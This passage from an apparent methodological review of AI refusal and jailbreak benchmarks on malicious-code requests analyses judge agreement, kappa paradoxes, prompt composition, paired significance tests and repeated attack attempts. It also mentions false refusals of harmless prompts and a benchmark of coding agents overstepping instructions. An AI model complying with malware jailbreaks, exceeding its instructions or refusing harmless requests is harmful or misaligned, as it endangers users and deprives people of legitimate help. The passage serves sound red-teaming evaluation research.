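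*RMCBench* puts meaningless output in a separate "unclear" class, which avoids the problem in principle. Counting unclear answers as refusals would raise the refusal rates of weak models but not strong ones. Vicuna-7B refused 23 of the 473 prompts (4.9%) and gave 52 unclear answers, so its rate would rise to 15.9% and overtake Zephyr-7B's. ChatGPT-4 gave no unclear answers, so its rate would stay at 36%.

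Unfinished answers cause the same difficulty in modern models that reason at length. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a model refused five of 100 harmless prompts and reached the length limit before answering another 21. Its false refusal rate is 5% if only refusals count and 26% if unfinished answers count too.

Partial help is harder to classify, and it's increasingly common now that OpenAI trains models to give safe completions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two judges from different model families and found that they agreed much more on borderline responses when it reduced three categories to two. Three people who labelled 1,000 responses to harmful programming requests for *Code Red!* (2025) agreed almost perfectly (pairwise kappas of 0.91 to 0.95, a measure explained below), but the only confusion was over how helpful an answer must be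 to count as harmless help instead of a refusal.

*Code Red!*, which isn't among the thirteen sets, shows that measuring agreement between raters is practical for harmful code. The raters discussed the labels beforehand and expanded the definitions, which presumably helped.

Labellers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two judgements behind that verdict, which the benchmark calls legitimization and enablement. One person then labelled the remaining 819 responses. One labeller may be enough for the final verdict, but the legitimization and enablement scores will depend a good deal on who that person was.

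### Separating requests for code from requests for knowledge

Even with a perfect judge, a refusal rate depends on how many of the prompts ask for code and how many ask for knowledge. The table breaks down the bank of 6,675 prompts that Young and Moody's five language models sorted by majority vote for *Code as a Weapon*. It also gives two measures of how well these judges agreed:

| Source | Code requests | Knowledge requests | Agreement between pairs of judges | Fleiss' kappa |
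|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,993 | 2 | 92.5% | −0.02 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 | 406 | 90.1% | 0.77 |
| CySecBench (filtered) | 702 | 1,118 | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 97.5% | −0.01 |
| MalwareBench (plain requests) | 320 | 0 | 98.9% | −0.01 |
| RedCode (malware prompts) | 160 | 0 | 85.0% | −0.08 |
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| JailbreakBench (code-related) | 6 | 4 | 95.6% | Too few to calculate |
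| All | 4,748 | 1,923 | 90.4% | 0.767 |

Four AdvBench prompts had no majority label.

A hypothetical model that refuses 90% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests would refuse about 78% of AdvBench, 71% of the filtered CySecBench prompts and 40% of *RMCBench*. Someone comparing those figures might conclude that *RMCBench* has much more effective prompts, when the figures differ only because the benchmarks contain different proportions of code requests.

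The bank's labels record whether a prompt asks for code, not whether the request is malicious. About a fifth of its code requests come from Scam2Prompt, where a refusal is usually a mistake, so researchers should leave those out or report them separately.

### What Fleiss' kappa measures

Raw agreement can be misleading, because judges who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are several judges:

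*κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

*P* is the judges' observed agreement, averaged over all prompts. Each prompt's score is the share of the ten possible pairs of judges that agree, which is 1 if all five judges agree, 0.6 if one dissents and 0.4 if two dissent. *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as the whole panel. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

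For the whole bank, *P* is 0.904. About 71% of the labels are "code", so two random labels would match with a probability of roughly 0.71² + 0.29², or 0.588. Kappa is then (0.904 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or 0.767, which is commonly called "substantial" agreement.

This number measures agreement about what the prompts ask for. It doesn't measure whether judges would agree on which responses are refusals, so it doesn't fill the gap that Young and Moody found in the thirteen sets. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since the five judges could share a misunderstanding.

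Kappa can be very low when nearly every item gets the same label, even if the judges mostly agree. On RedCode's 160 prompts, all five judges chose "code" for 100 and four of the five chose it for the other 60, so observed agreement is *P* = 0.850. But because 92.5% of the labels are "code", the agreement expected by chance is *Pₑ* = 0.861, which makes kappa −0.08. Taken at face value, this means the judges agreed less often than expected by chance, although the majority chose "code" for every prompt.

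Chance agreement is so high here that a few dissenting votes can bring kappa close to zero, even when the judges agree on almost every prompt. Statisticians have known about this paradox since at least 1990. It affects four of the eight sources in the bank, and Young and Moody sensibly report raw agreement beside kappa for those. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, since five judges who answered "code" every time without reading the prompts would score 100%. If a set contains no knowledge requests, neither number can show whether the judges would recognise one.

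Studies of refusal will have the same problem with kappa as models improve, because a model that refuses nearly everything also produces nearly identical labels. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their instructions, already has this problem. One judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The average of the judge's four kappas, 0.30, makes the judge look poor but is weak evidence of its quality.

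Missing labels can also distort agreement. One of the five judges in the prompt bank, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, returned nothing for 123 prompts, 115 of them from AdvBench, apparently because a filter at the company hosting it blocked them. The overall kappa excludes the 123 prompts, so it covers fewer of the most openly harmful requests. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports a more extreme case from another subject, in which one judge declined a quarter of the items in a task and another declined none. A judge that is itself trained to refuse is unlikely to skip items at random.

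The strongest evidence for the distinction between code and knowledge is that two panels with mostly different judges agreed on 97.62% of the prompts that both had labelled clearly. *Code as a Weapon* says the panels had no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both. *A Validated Prompt Bank* says the first panel reached a majority on all 3,133 prompts, but *Code as a Weapon* counts 98 of those prompts as having had no majority. Neither discrepancy seriously threatens the distinction, because most of the judges changed and agreement was still high.

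Young and Moody attribute the drop in kappa from 0.876 for the first version to 0.767 for the second to harder prompts. That can't be the whole reason, because kappa also fell from 0.775 to 0.664 on CySecBench, where the prompts were the same. Leaving out one unusual judge raises the overall kappa to 0.832, so part of the drop comes from the new panel.

### The unpublished gap between code and knowledge

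Young and Moody's other evidence for the distinction is their unpublished test of 13 code-specialised models, which found a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 points between the two kinds of request. This evidence needs more caution than the labels do. Their review even garbles the direction of the gap. It describes the models as refusing nearly all the knowledge requests and "complying" with the matching code requests "at substantially lower rates", which would literally mean that they were stricter about code. Young and Moody evidently meant that the models refused code requests less often, since compliance with the knowledge requests was already close to zero and could hardly be much lower for code.

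The results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the prompts, the judge or the figures for each model. The test material may also introduce a confound. All 388 knowledge requests in the first version of the bank come from AdvBench, while its code requests come from four sources. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and it includes requests about fraud and weapons, which models may refuse more readily than requests about software. If the test used all of both sets, some of the gap could reflect the source and subject of the requests. Comparing only AdvBench's code and knowledge requests would remove the difference in source but not in subject.

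A cleaner test would ask each model to write a particular kind of malware and, separately, to explain how it works. The gaps range from 4.5 points, which could easily be noise, to 71.8 points, which would be a serious flaw in a model, so it is better to wait for the details.

### Comparing two models properly

Suppose that a tester sends models A and B the same 320 plain requests and has the same reliable judge label all the answers. A refuses 195 of them, or 61%. The 95% margin of error is

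*1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 320) ≈ 0.053*

or about 5.3 points either way. A's refusal rate on requests of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 66%. This margin covers only the luck of which requests the tester happened to choose. It doesn't cover a biased judge or an unrepresentative prompt set, and as MalwareBench shows, the judge alone can matter much more.

B refuses 175 requests, or 55%. If the two models had faced different requests, the margin on the difference between them would be about 7.6 points. The observed difference of 6.25 points would be inconclusive. But because they faced the same requests, the tester can look at them one by one:

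| | B refused | B did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A refused | 155 | 40 |
| A did not refuse | 20 | 105 |

The models behaved alike on 260 requests, which carry no information about which of them refuses more. The other 60 do. If the models were equally resistant, those 60 should split roughly evenly, but A alone refused 40 and B alone refused 20. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is:

*(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67*

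A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 100 tests (p ≈ 0.01), so it is fairly good evidence that A refuses more often, even though the totals alone looked inconclusive. Readers need each model's result on each request to make this calculation, so a study that publishes only averages leaves out much of its evidence.

Testing every pair of models in a ranking for a significant difference can produce false positives. A ranking of 29 models contains 406 pairs, so even if all the models were equally resistant, about 20 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers should choose their comparisons in advance or set a stricter threshold.

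#### Variants of the same request

MalwareBench's 3,520 jailbroken prompts are 11 versions of each of 320 requests. A model that refuses one version of a request for ransomware is more likely to refuse the other ten, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. The margin of error for a refusal rate of 61% is therefore wider than the 1.6 points the formula gives for 3,520 independent prompts.

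A standard correction divides the number of prompts by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate. If *ρ* were 0.3, the 3,520 prompts would count as 880 independent ones, and the margin would double to 3.2 points. If the versions always gave the same result, the prompts would count as 320, and the margin would return to 5.3 points. The real correlation is unknown, but a researcher with the individual results would not need to guess it. They could repeatedly resample whole requests, with all their versions, and see how much the average changes.

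CIRCLE needs this correction even more, because its 1,200 indirect prompts consist of 60 tasks with 20 cover stories each.

#### Checking the judge on each model

The judge needs to be checked separately for each model in the comparison. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* is a good example of how to do this. A person labelled 250 responses from the study's four conditions, including extra ones that were difficult for the judge. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have changed the success rates by up to seven points but wouldn't have reversed any of the main results. A similar check on CodeGen and o1-preview would have quickly revealed GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

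At least two people should label some of the same responses, and the study should report both their raw agreement and their kappa. It should also count refusals, useless answers and harmful answers separately, so that readers can apply a different scoring convention.

#### Repeated tries

Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 is *1 − 0.95²⁰*, or 64%. A study that allows 20 attempts could therefore report a 64% success rate where a study that allows a single attempt reports 5%, even if the model behaves the same way in both.

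Researchers can't convert between success rates for single and repeated tries from the average alone. A 5% average could mean that every request has a 5% chance of success on each try, or that one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case 20 tries would still give 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues found evidence that this difference matters when they sampled repeated answers to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Average success on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts varied much more as the temperature rose.

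Two models with the same single-try result could therefore differ greatly against a persistent attacker, and so could the same model run at two different temperatures. *RMCBench* used a temperature of 0.75 and MalwareBench used 0.9, which is another small reason not to compare their figures directly.

Repeated tries also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a model never helps an attacker but the judge wrongly marks 2% of its responses as successes, the judge would report at least one success for 33% of requests over 20 independent tries. Someone should read each supposedly successful response, or run it in isolation if it is a program, before counting it as a jailbreak.
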